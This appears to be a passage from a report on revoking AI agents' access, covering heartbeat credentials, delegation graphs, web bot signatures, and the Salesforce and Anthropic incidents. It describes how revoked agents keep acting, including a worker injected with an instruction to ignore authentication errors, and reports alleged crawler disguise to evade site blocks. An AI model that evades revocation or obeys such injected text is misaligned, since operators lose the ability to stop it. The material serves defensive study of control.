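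Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and the operator stops the parent immediately afterwards. The relying party accepts heartbeats from up to three intervals ago, so this one works until 12:00:40, 40 seconds after the stop. If the operator instead stops the parent just before 12:00:10, the heartbeat still expires at 12:00:40, about 30 seconds after the stop. A relying party whose clock is 30 seconds slow would extend the worst case to 70 seconds.

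A one-hour OAuth token can remain usable for 3,600 seconds, which is 90 times as long. This comparison favors heartbeats, since five-minute certificates would cut the advantage to 7.5 times, and a relying party that fetches a revocation list every minute would also learn of revocations fairly quickly. The stronger argument for heartbeats is that they work when the relying party is cut off from the issuer. They also handle a problem described in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), in which a descendant that was offline during the revocation may return later and present a stored permission. Under HBHC, its stored heartbeat would be too old.

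The limit applies to authentication, so sessions already open add to the delay here too. Deochake avoids this by checking before every request an agent makes to a tool (a tool call).

### What the experiments found

In one test, five GPT-4o-mini workers were making continuous tool calls when Deochake killed their orchestrator. With OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake recorded, and the tokens had nearly an hour left before they expired. With HBHC set to a 20-second limit, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none.

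The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so they could make about 160 in the 40 seconds that the recommended settings allow. An agent that can do serious damage in one call therefore needs a shorter window or a separate approval step.

A larger test had 49 agents on four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds; the limit was again 20 seconds. In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. With only software filters to stop it, the worker made 20 calls after revocation. Under HBHC, all ten of its attempts failed.

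The protocol adds little delay. Across five software tasks, it raised the total time from 19,561 to 19,700 milliseconds, or 0.71%. Deochake also created between 10 and 10,000 child credentials under one parent, and each check took about 0.21 milliseconds regardless of how many children there were. This test measured the cryptography on one workstation and did not involve running 10,000 agents.

Lost heartbeats can make relying parties refuse agents that have done nothing wrong. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals and dropped heartbeats at random:

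| Heartbeats lost | Legitimate attempts refused |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 1.24% |

A running child loses access only after missing four heartbeats in a row. When 10% of heartbeats go missing, the chance of that is 0.01%, so most of the 0.15% probably comes from the start of the simulation, when a child that misses its first heartbeat has no earlier one to use.

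The simulation treats each lost heartbeat as independent, but in an outage every child misses every heartbeat. Deochake acknowledges that a legitimate swarm would then freeze after 40 seconds. The parent can sign some heartbeats in advance to cover short interruptions, but stopping the parent does not cancel the ones it has already handed out. Three spare heartbeats would keep the agents running 30 seconds longer in an outage, but also 30 seconds longer after a revocation.

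Deochake states two other limits. First, HBHC does not detect misbehaviour, so the total exposure is the time it takes someone to notice the problem plus the zombie window. If noticing takes an hour, shortening the zombie window by a few minutes makes little difference. Second, anyone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep signing heartbeats, so someone has to tell relying parties over the network to reject that key. Deochake assumes that protected hardware will prevent the theft. Since HBHC computes the heartbeat key from the parent's main identity key, the hardware has to protect both.

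### A heartbeat for a whole model or platform

Deochake tested HBHC on single swarms, but it could in principle cover every agent of one model or platform. The discussion below is inferred from the protocol, and nobody appears to have tried it at that scale.

Suppose that Xenon, the developer in the earlier examples, signed a heartbeat for Xenon 2 every 10 seconds, and that relying parties required it from every agent using that model. Xenon could disable the whole class within about 40 seconds by stopping the heartbeat. This would require no action from the 40 organizations that had to cooperate to stop 20,000 agents in the APKI example, and no message to relying parties. An operator could still escape by labelling its agents as a different model.

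Sending the heartbeats would be cheap. Each is 168 bytes, so a million agents would need about 17 megabytes a second in total.

But an outage at Xenon would have the same effect. A service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year, and any interruption longer than about 40 seconds would begin to disable agents that had nothing wrong with them. The relying party could not tell the two situations apart.

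A signed shutdown notice would help, and HBHC already includes an optional heartbeat that announces a revocation. Relying parties could refuse agents as soon as they receive that notice, but allow an hour without heartbeats if no notice arrives. However, an attacker who blocked both the notice and the heartbeats could keep a revoked agent running for that hour, which is the usual weakness of systems that fail open.

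Other parts of HBHC would also have to change. In a swarm, the parent computes its children's private keys, so a developer acting as the parent could impersonate every customer's agent. It would be safer for agents to create their own keys and for Xenon to sign their credentials.

HBHC's method of stopping a single child would not work for Xenon either. The parent stops sending heartbeats to that child, but all the children use the same heartbeat, so the excluded one can copy it from a sibling. Thousands of unrelated companies could hardly keep the heartbeat secret. Xenon would need an ordinary revocation list to stop one bad agent. Without one, it might have to choose between leaving that agent running and stopping them all.

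Microsoft already offers a similarly broad way to disable agents, although it works through a central login service. Companies use the service to create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. Microsoft says that disabling a blueprint stops its agents from authenticating, and that deleting it also removes the identities made from it, though the deletion can be undone within 30 days. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that existing agents may begin to fail. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the company's documentation, an administrator can now disable a shared blueprint for all customer organizations at once, which may stop agents in those other organizations from working.

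### Agents with more than one parent

HBHC gives each agent one parent, but real systems often share agents. Suppose a company's root authorizes a scheduling agent, A, and a billing agent, B. Both of them delegate work to a records agent, C, which in turn delegates to D, an agent at another company:

- Root → A → C → D
- Root → B → C → D

If A withdraws its permission from C, C should arguably keep working for B. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a rule. They treat each delegation as a link in a graph and define the agents that should lose authority as:

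T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the graph, e is the withdrawn link, and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a root by a chain of valid links. The system lists the authorized agents before and after removing the link, and revokes those that appear only on the first list.

The next table compares the rule with two simpler methods. A tree cascade revokes everything below the withdrawn link. A single-company cascade does the same but cannot detect agents at other companies.

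| Withdrawn link | Should lose authority | Tree cascade revokes | Single-company cascade revokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | Nobody | C, D | C |
| Root → A | A | A, C, D | A, C |
| C → D | D | D | Nobody |
| A → C and B → C together | C, D | C, D | C |

In the last row, withdrawing either A → C or B → C alone disables nobody, but withdrawing both leaves C and D with no authority. Software that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately on the original graph, then combines the results, would therefore revoke nobody. In 39,991 simulated batches, this shortcut missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. The mistake would matter most in an emergency, when an operator is likely to withdraw many links together.

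Liu and colleagues tested the rule on records of 500 runs in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another valid parent after one link was withdrawn. VERA preserved the agent every time, while the tree cascade always revoked it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade was correct 35.7% of the time and the single-company cascade 49.0%. Liu and colleagues designed these workflows themselves, so the percentages do not show how often the problem occurs in practice. But when they examined 28 LangGraph applications written by others, 31 of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted contained an agent with several parents.

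VERA assumes that permission from any one parent is enough. That suits delegated work but not class-wide revocation. If C runs a faulty model, it should stop even if both A and B still give it permission. A relying party could handle both cases by requiring at least one valid delegation and a valid credential for C's model.

Even if C stays authorized, the system must still decide what to do with work that A has already ordered. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its manager loses the authority behind the export. The export should go ahead only if an independent permission supports it. To decide this, the system has to record who granted which permissions, as well as which agents could reach one another before the revocation.

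In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) would let a shared worker continue a job only if the other parent's authority covers it and the job is formally moved to that authority first. Otherwise worker C, shared by parents A and B, could finish A's forbidden export using B's permission.

### When a revocation is complete

Even a correct list of agents to revoke does not stop them until the services they use enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

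| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The notice is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The receiving server has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiving server has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the agent |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

A gateway is a server that checks an agent's authority before passing its request to a tool. In the main experiment, two receiving servers each controlled four gateways. Both servers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the researchers blocked one from passing it on to its gateways. Of 225 calls by the revoked agent, all 112 assigned to those gateways succeeded, and each wrote a file or a database row. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of 16 machines. When the revocation reached the gateways normally,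 no call succeeded.

The 50% failure rate comes from how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not predict how often real revocations fail. It shows that a receiver can correctly report that it stored a revocation while half the gateways do not act on it. The sample reply in Chen and Su's draft reads "completed" and gives a count of 15 revoked tokens, but includes no confirmation from any gateway.

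Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent on ten file and database tasks, revoking its authority after its first tool call. When the revocation was delivered normally, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the blocked connection, it made 344 calls, all of which got through, and 145 of them changed a file or database. The agent could make these changes even though it was poor at the tasks, passing only four of 60 runs.

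Heartbeats would probably have prevented these failures, since a gateway that checks for a recent heartbeat does not need to receive a notice. But when Liu and colleagues compared simplified models of ten revocation methods, their version of HBHC failed for other reasons. It left no record of revocations, and it sent 12 messages per gateway, above their limit of 8.1.

Heartbeats also cannot recall work that a service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which the controller cancels a task and revokes its token, and the program exits, but a remote queue still holds the job. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone and after revocation at the source alone. It failed only when the service that would carry it out had also blocked the old authority.

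Confirming stage C4 requires a list of every gateway that might accept the agent. A company can list the gateways for its own tools, but probably nobody has such a list for a model that thousands of companies use. The model's developer could therefore disable the class without being able to confirm that every service had stopped accepting it.

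## Platform keys for web agents: Web Bot Auth and the removal of Perplexity from Cloudflare's verified list

Nobody has a list of every website that might receive an agent's requests, but a few companies screen traffic for a large share of those sites. Cloudflare, a content delivery and security company, handles around 20% of web traffic, according to PC Gamer, so its decision to stop trusting an agent platform can affect many sites at once. In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its list of verified bots.

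Cloudflare recognized Perplexity's crawlers by the name in their requests and the internet addresses the requests came from. A newer method called Web Bot Auth uses signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain that the older signals are weak because anyone can copy a name, and a data center address reveals more about the cloud company that owns it than about the customer renting it.

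### How a platform signs a web request

Under Web Bot Auth, an agent platform publishes its public keys in a file on its own domain, called a key directory, and signs the requests its agents send. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for online shops, includes a request that ChatGPT's agent signed on August 1, 2025. It works like this:

1. The agent lists what the signature will cover: the site's domain, the type of request, the path of the page and the address of ChatGPT's own website.
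2. It adds the time (13:01:38 UTC), an expiry time one hour later, a random number and a fingerprint of the key it is using.
3. It signs all of this with the private key and sends the signature along with the request.
4. The site fetches the key directory from a fixed location on ChatGPT's domain, finds the key with that fingerprint and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.

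A site can leave the last step to a company such as Cloudflare, Akamai or Fastly. Mastercard recommends this because the shop then needs no new code.

A valid signature shows that someone holding one of ChatGPT's keys signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or has permission for what it requests.

### One address for all of a platform's users

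The site identifies the agent by the address of the key directory, not by the key. If a platform replaces its keys, it therefore keeps its reputation, and any existing blocks still apply. If a site blocks ChatGPT's directory address, it refuses every request signed in ChatGPT's name, whoever the user is.

This is already a form of class-wide revocation, although the hierarchy has only one level. There is no root above the platforms, so each site has to either decide for itself to distrust a platform or follow a shared list. As with revoking Alder in the earlier example, blocking a platform's address stops all its agents, even if only one of them runs a faulty model.

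Web Bot Auth gives the site no standard way to be more selective. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public "card" on which a platform describes itself. The card has fields for the platform's name, contact details, purpose, expected number of requests, and whether a user or an automatic process triggers the requests. It has no field for the model, its version or the individual user.

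The omission of users is deliberate. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let websites track that person, and they prefer keys that represent a company or a role. They advise a developer with two agents to give each its own keys and directory. A platform could do the same for each of its models, and sites could then block one model and keep the rest. But the platform would have to choose to do this, and sites would have to trust it to sign with the right key.

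### Removing a key and removing a platform

A platform that discovers a stolen key can delete it from the directory, but sites may keep accepting it until they next fetch the file. The sample directory in Meunier and Major's draft allows sites to keep a copy for a day. By the formula for lists, the worst-case delay would be 24 hours plus the length of any open session. The draft defines no faster way to revoke a key. Blocking a platform's address is much quicker, because a site can apply the block to the next request.

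The rules for outages are better than those of the heartbeat scheme, in which relying parties could not tell a shutdown from a broken server. A site must stop accepting a key if the directory loads without it, but must keep its existing copy of the directory if the download fails. An attacker who can block the download may therefore be able to keep a stolen key in use.

Careless checking could also punish the wrong platform. Suppose a site has learned Birch's key and remembers it only by its fingerprint. Birch could then sign a request and give Alder's address as its own. The site would find the key, confirm the signature and attribute the request to Alder, which would have no way to detect this. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to match the key with the address where it was published.

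Guerreiro and colleagues describe a registry for sites that rely on a shared list of platforms. It can be as simple as a text file of the platforms' addresses. When the registry's operator removes a platform, the registry can send a signed "delete" notice to subscribers, who should then download the list again to confirm the removal. A subscriber that misses the notice will find out at its next download. Removal from a registry is the closest Web Bot Auth comes to letting an issuer revoke a platform. A mistaken deletion could spread as quickly as a justified one, and the proposal doesn't set criteria for when a removal is justified.

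### An unfinished standard

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group was due to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operational advice in August. In early September, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page still listed no documents for either deadline. The group adopted Meunier and Major's proposal only on September 1, according to the IETF's document history. Unlike the five certificate drafts for agents, this proposal has a working group's backing, and companies were using its method before the group adopted it.

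Some participants doubted that Web Bot Auth was the right approach. Notes from the IETF's November 2025 meeting in Montreal record that Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to define the problem first, and that Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. Rescorla and a colleague later proposed an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which would let sites admit wanted bots and limit their requests without tying a request to a particular sender. That would protect small or unpopular platforms, but it would presumably also make it harder for a site to exclude a dangerous platform by name. The group's July 2026 agenda gave each proposal 40 minutes.

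Concentration of power is a related worry. The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* for the group said the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. Meunier and Major's design leaves the decision to each site, so it does not create one by itself. But Meunier works for Cloudflare, which also checks signatures and maintains a list of verified bots for its customers. If most sites accept Cloudflare's defaults, its list could become a choke point.

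### What Cloudflare found, and what Perplexity disputed

The Perplexity case began when Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages, even though they had told its crawlers to stay away and had blocked both PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User by name. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe the investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbade all bots from visiting them and blocked the two declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave detailed answers about their contents.

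Corral and colleagues concluded that Perplexity disguised its crawler when a site blocked it. The disguised requests were labelled as coming from the Chrome browser on a Mac. They used addresses outside Perplexity's published range and moved between networks. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler, Perplexity-User. When the team ran the same test on ChatGPT, its crawler stopped as instructed and no disguised requests followed.

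Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic. According to PC Gamer, Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers for many customers, and that Perplexity's own share was under 45,000 a day. If so, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it.

Both accounts could be partly right. The test sites were new and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, so some undeclared request probably did fetch the pages for Perplexity. But a handful of test sites can't show who sent millions of requests to other sites. Cloudflare attributed those requests using machine learning and network signals, which are open to the kind of error Perplexity alleged.

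Perplexity also objected to being treated as a crawler. Its *Agents or Bots* (2025) contrasts AI assistants with the older bots that index websites, and Montti reports in Search Engine Journal that Perplexity argued Cloudflare risks blocking legitimate requests made for users. This is a reasonable objection to a blanket ban on bots, but a weaker answer to the customers who complained, because they had blocked Perplexity-User specifically.

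### What the removal could not stop

Cloudflare responded by removing Perplexity's verified status and adding the fingerprint of the disguised traffic to a rule that blocks AI crawlers. Even customers on its free plan can use this rule.

The removal applied to Perplexity's declared identity. Sites that admit all verified bots presumably stopped giving its crawlers special treatment, even when they were fetching a page for a user who had done nothing wrong. The removal could not affect the disguised requests, which had never relied on verified status. By Cloudflare's figures, these made up between 11% and 23% of declared and disguised traffic combined. Only the second measure and Cloudflare's existing tests for telling bots from people dealt with them, and Cloudflare says the disguised requests had already failed those tests.

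Removing a platform from a list therefore affects honestly identified traffic the most. It also gives a platform that expects to be removed a reason to hide its identity.

Signatures might have settled part of the dispute. Corral and colleagues identified Perplexity's declared crawlers by name and address range, and mention no signed requests from Perplexity. Meunier and Major show how an agent and a remote browser service can each sign the same request. If BrowserBase and its customers had all signed requests this way, Cloudflare could have counted Perplexity's requests separately and blocked them without affecting BrowserBase's other customers. If Perplexity had signed only its declared crawlers' requests, the disguised traffic would have been just as hard to attribute.

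### How card networks approve shopping agents

Payment companies have added an approval step to Web Bot Auth. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 (Visa, 2025), and Mastercard has a similar program called Agent Pay. Both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate agents (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*).

Visa vets companies through a process it calls "Know Your Agent", according to its *Security and Trust*. VentureBeat reports that each approved agent receives its own key and that shops check the agent's signatures against Visa's registry. The agent can also send data, separate from its identity, showing whether the shopper already has an account with the shop.

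According to Mastercard's guide, an agent must verify the shopper's identity and consent, avoid handling real card numbers, record the shopper's instructions accurately and follow privacy rules to pass certification. The network then adds the agent to a registry of trusted agents.

The guide does not explain how Mastercard would suspend an agent that later broke these rules. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how shops can recognize an approved agent, but not how Visa would suspend one. Neither document specifies who can order a suspension, how fast it takes effect or whether the platform can appeal.

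The networks appear to have the technical means to cut off a platform. In Mastercard's sample request, the signature points to a key directory run by Mastercard, not by the agent's platform. Mastercard could delete one platform's key from that directory, and shops would stop accepting the key once their copies of it expired. Mastercard could also refuse the platform's payments, since approved agents pay with substitute card numbers that only the network can convert into real ones. A suspended agent might then still be able to browse a shop but not pay with those numbers.

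A shop acting alone would find it harder to block agents selectively. Agents that use Mastercard's directory all share its address, so blocking that address would exclude them all. The shop could block a single key by its fingerprint, but only until the platform replaced the key.

Cloudflare planned to broaden approval further with a setting that, according to PPC Land, would admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard and bypass a site's other bot protections. If a card network suspended a platform, the platform's agents would lose this access at every shop using the setting, including shops unfamiliar with the platform.

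### Agents that stop signing

A platform removed from a list can stop signing its requests or start again under a new domain, so exclusion works only where sites refuse agents that do not sign. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the system for honest platforms that want sites to recognize them.

Card networks have not settled on that policy. Mastercard says its acceptance framework lets shops serve approved agents while blocking untrusted traffic, but its guide for shops advises against blocking an agent solely because it is unregistered. Some customers run their own open-source agents, such as OpenClaw, which have no registration. The guide recommends the usual card security checks for these agents. This is fair to those customers, but a suspended agent could drop its signature and receive the same treatment.

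A service that only programs use can reject every unsigned request, but a public website that did so would shut out people, whose browsers don't sign requests either. To block unsigned agents, the website has to tell them apart from people, using the same kinds of clues that Cloudflare and Perplexity disagreed about. The working group's charter excludes techniques for doing this.

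## Salesforce's revocation of every Drift and Gainsight token

Businesses use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers, sales and support cases. Salesforce can cut off an outside program more easily than a public website can, because the program needs a token issued by Salesforce to reach those records. In August 2025, Salesforce and the vendor of Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites, cancelled every token that gave Drift access to the records. In November, Salesforce cancelled every token for Gainsight, whose software helps companies retain customers. Both times, intruders had been using some of the tokens to reach the data of Salesforce's customers.

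### One app, many tokens

Salesforce treats an outside program such as Drift as a connected app, with one identity for all the app's customers. Once a business's administrator approves the connection through OAuth, Salesforce issues Drift an access token for that business's data and a refresh token that Drift can exchange for new access tokens. Drift therefore holds separate tokens for each business. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) points out that the app inherits the privileges of the user who approved it.

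This is a two-level hierarchy without certificates, with the app's identity above its tokens. Salesforce can cancel one business's tokens or all of the app's tokens. It can also disable the app, which prevents anyone from getting new tokens. Customers can log in again after Salesforce cancels every token, but disabling the app cuts them off until Salesforce enables it again.

Salesforce is both the issuer and the relying party for its tokens, so it has no revocation list to distribute. But revoking them has no effect on other services. Drift also held tokens from Google and other services, and there was no common issuer above these services and Salesforce.

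The app's identity stands for a platform, so it could not single out a faulty model any more than the five certificate drafts could.

### Drift in August 2025

Salesloft, which owned Drift, also sells a larger sales platform under its own name. The dates below come from Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and a report by Google's security researchers, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

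| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder enters Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code |
| Not published | The intruder enters Drift's cloud servers and copies customers' tokens |
| August 8–18 | The intruder uses the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft detects the problem and, with Salesforce, revokes every Drift token for Salesforce |
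| August 28, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables the Drift app, so customers can no longer reconnect it |
| August 28, by 19:16 UTC | Salesforce disables all of Salesloft's other integrations too |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift itself offline |
| September 7 | Salesforce restores the Salesloft integrations, but not Drift |
| September 16 | Drift comes back online |

Google knew of more than 700 organizations that the theft might have affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Salesforce mentioned only "a small number of customers". Both could be true because Salesforce has many customers, but Google's figure is more informative. Neither company published how many businesses lost the integration.

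After the revocation on August 20, a customer's administrator only had to disconnect Drift, log in again and wait about a minute. But Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's announcement did not indicate that the tokens had already been stolen. Salesloft also invited customers to issue new tokens to Drift, from which the old ones had been taken. Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired, later dated the intrusion from March 22 to September 5. Salesloft reported no sign of continuing misuse, but a business that reconnected promptly was trusting servers that nobody had yet cleared. This is the same mistake as reissuing certificates under a stolen key, and disabling the app eight days later corrected it.

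A faster revocation channel would have made little difference. The intruder began exporting data 12 days before anyone cancelled a token. Nearly all of the exposure came from the time it took to notice the problem, as with Deochake's heartbeats.

### The wider suspension

Salesforce's second action on August 28 affected businesses that used Salesloft's main platform, even those that had never used Drift. They could no longer import Salesforce records into Salesloft or log their sales activity back to Salesforce, and the forecasting tools stopped working. They could still make calls, send emails and book meetings.

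Salesloft's own AI agents also kept running. Its research and email agents used the data they had last copied from Salesforce, along with newer information from other sources. Drift's chat agent stayed on customers' websites until Salesloft switched it off on September 5. Revoking an agent's token for one service doesn't stop the agent, which may keep working from old data.

Salesloft objected mildly. It called the suspension a precaution initiated by Salesforce and said there was no evidence of malicious activity on the main Salesloft platform. By September 6, Mandiant had largely confirmed this. It found only limited reconnaissance on that platform and verified that the platform was technically separate from Drift. The ten-day suspension was probably unnecessary, but Salesforce could not have known that on August 28.

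Reconnecting took longer for some customers because the two systems had kept running separately and their records no longer matched. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) explains that its staff had to help each customer reconcile the data before turning synchronization back on. When Salesforce closed its public notice in June 2026, the last update still listed Drift as disabled "until further notice".

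### Gainsight in November 2025

At 03:53 UTC on November 20, Gainsight announced that it was investigating reports of failed connections to Salesforce. Forty minutes later, according to Gainsight's *Salesforce Connection Restoration* (2025), it identified the cause as Salesforce's revocation of its access. In August, 43 minutes after Salesforce published news of the suspension, Salesloft had likewise announced an investigation into unexplained disconnections. Salesforce seems not to have warned the people who ran either vendor's status page.

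This time Salesforce revoked the tokens of every app that Gainsight published. Estimates of how many customers the intruders had reached varied widely:

- Salesforce first gave Gainsight a list of three customers and sent a longer one on November 21, according to Gainsight's *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs Archive November 22nd Updates and Prior* (2025).
- Google told the news site CyberScoop that more than 200 Salesforce instances might be affected, as Briefly's *Salesforce data once again leaked via third-party application* recounts. An instance is one customer's own copy of the software.
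- Gainsight's chief executive, Chuck Ganapathi, knew of only "a handful of customers" whose data the intruders had affected, according to Gainsight's *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025).

Google counted possible victims, while Ganapathi counted known ones, and Gainsight also had an interest in reporting a low number. According to Briefly, Gainsight has over 1,000 customers. If each had connected one Salesforce instance, roughly four in five lost the connection without being among Google's possible victims, and nearly all lost it without being among Ganapathi's known ones.

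Other services then restricted Gainsight on their own. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, removed Gainsight's app from its marketplace on November 20 as a precaution, although nobody had seen suspicious activity there. Zendesk, which sells customer support software, and Gong, which sells sales software, also cut their connections to Gainsight. Google disabled Gainsight's login client, so some customers who signed in with a Google account could not open Gainsight. Before Google would restore the client, Gainsight had to revoke its tokens, replace its secrets and pass a security assessment, according to *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (Krempges, 2025).

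Salesforce let customers reconnect Gainsight's main product on December 10, after 20 days. HubSpot followed on December 18, Gong on December 19 and Zendesk by December 25. Salesforce approved new connection packages for four more Gainsight products on December 27. One of them, PX, had connection problems until February 23, 2026, according to Pingoru's *Gainsight PX incident* (2025), a copy of the vendor's status page.

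### Reach and collateral

| | Drift and Salesloft | Gainsight |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly affected by the theft | More than 700 organizations | More than 200 Salesforce instances |
| Lost the Salesforce connection | Every Drift customer using it, then every Salesloft customer using it | Every customer using it |
| Other products suspended | Salesloft's sales platform | Five products besides the main one |
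| Time until Salesforce restored the first product | 10 days | 20 days |

In both cases Salesforce had good reason to revoke every token for the compromised app. It could see which tokens the intruder had misused, but probably not which others the intruder had copied and not yet used.

The case for suspending the vendors' other products is weaker. Staircase, one of the five other Gainsight products, ran on entirely separate systems, according to Krempges, and lost its connection only because Gainsight published it. CrowdStrike, a second security firm, found no sign of an intruder in any of the five and confirmed that they were separate from the main product. Salesforce could disable apps one at a time, as it had with Drift, but it suspended Gainsight's apps as a group because they shared a publisher.

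Investigators did not establish this for Gainsight until December 8, 18 days after the revocation. If, before an incident, a vendor had an outside audit showing that its products were separate, Salesforce might be able to leave the tokens for unaffected products active. The audit would have to be recent enough to trust, and Salesforce would still be taking a risk.

### Customers' reactions and the work of reconnecting

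Some customers cut off Drift themselves without waiting for Salesforce. Kantata, a software company, told its customers that it had stopped using the app. Tenable, a security company affected by the theft, removed Drift from its Salesforce instance and replaced the credentials connected with it.

Gainsight's customers complained mainly about communication. On Gainsight's forum, several Europeans objected that its live briefings were at 7 or 9 p.m. their time. Another customer suggested one daily progress update instead of the same wording several times a day. Krempges replied that the company had scheduled the briefings for times when the outside investigators and its own experts could attend.

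To reconnect Gainsight, each customer needed an administrator to install a new package or grant an extra permission, then authorize the connection again. Before reconnection began, Gainsight switched off the import of Salesforce contacts into its automated customer programs, because outdated records could have started the wrong programs. Customers had to check each program and turn the import back on.

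In January 2026, some of the restored connections failed again. Salesforce was enforcing a 30-day limit on each authorization, even for connections in constant use. Gainsight had not expected this and announced on January 26 that Salesforce had removed the limit.

### What the revocation did not reach

The Drift intruder also had tokens for Drift Email, an integration that reads customers' email at Google. On August 9 the intruder used them to open a very small number of accounts. Salesforce could not cancel these tokens because Google had issued them. Larsen and colleagues confirmed the theft on August 28, and Google then revoked the tokens and disabled the integration. The tokens had apparently remained valid for eight days after Salesforce revoked its own Drift tokens. During that time, Salesloft was telling customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident had not affected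 them.

Salesloft later went further than any single service could by replacing all the connected-app secret keys it managed centrally. A connected app presents its own key along with a customer's token, so replacing the keys invalidated the affected OAuth tokens together. This class-wide revocation depended on the vendor being honest and back in control of its systems.

Even that did not revoke the API keys that some customers had created themselves to connect Drift to other services. Salesloft could not cancel these keys, and asked each customer to find them and revoke them at the service that had issued them.

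Revoking the tokens also could not bring back the stolen data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder mainly wanted credentials and had searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Businesses sometimes paste such secrets into support cases. A password found there kept working until its owner changed it, no matter how quickly Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens.

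### Klue in June 2026

The best-documented similar case in 2026 involved Klue, whose AI platform gathers information about its customers' competitors. *Another OAuth Hack* (Martin, 2026) puts Klue's customer base at 500, including Gainsight.

On June 11, an intruder added code to the Klue service that handles connections to other software and used it to collect customers' tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and warned Klue on June 12. Klue replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). On June 17, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that it had disabled Klue's app for every customer.

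The response to the Klue breach came about a day after the intruder stole the tokens, while the response to the Drift breach came 12 days after the first known misuse of Drift's tokens. The intruder still had time to copy data in bulk. More than a dozen organizations confirmed that the theft had affected them, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. Several of them were security companies. The intruder had stolen tokens for at least nine services, including Slack, Zoom and Google Drive. Gong also disabled the Klue app, and Klue shut off several other integrations.

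Klue was still restoring connections when CrowdStrike finished its investigation on June 30. Salesforce marked its notice as resolved on July 17 without saying whether customers could reconnect. Pingoru's *Klue incident* (2026) gives both July 7 and September 28 as the end date of the wider outage, so it is unclear how long the outage lasted.

A narrower defence is to accept a vendor's tokens only from the vendor's own internet addresses. Salesloft published a list of Drift's addresses, and Krempges advised Gainsight's customers to set up similar restrictions. Many of the requests in the Drift theft came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so this check would have blocked them without disconnecting anyone. It would not stop an intruder working from inside the vendor's servers, and the activity Salesforce reported to Klue came from Klue's own integration service.

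## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Cloudflare and Salesforce disabled agents by platform. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all their users at once. None of the five certificate drafts can disable every agent that uses a given model by revoking one issuer. Anthropic withdrew the models in under five hours by refusing requests for them, without revoking credentials.

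### The order and the reasons for it

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

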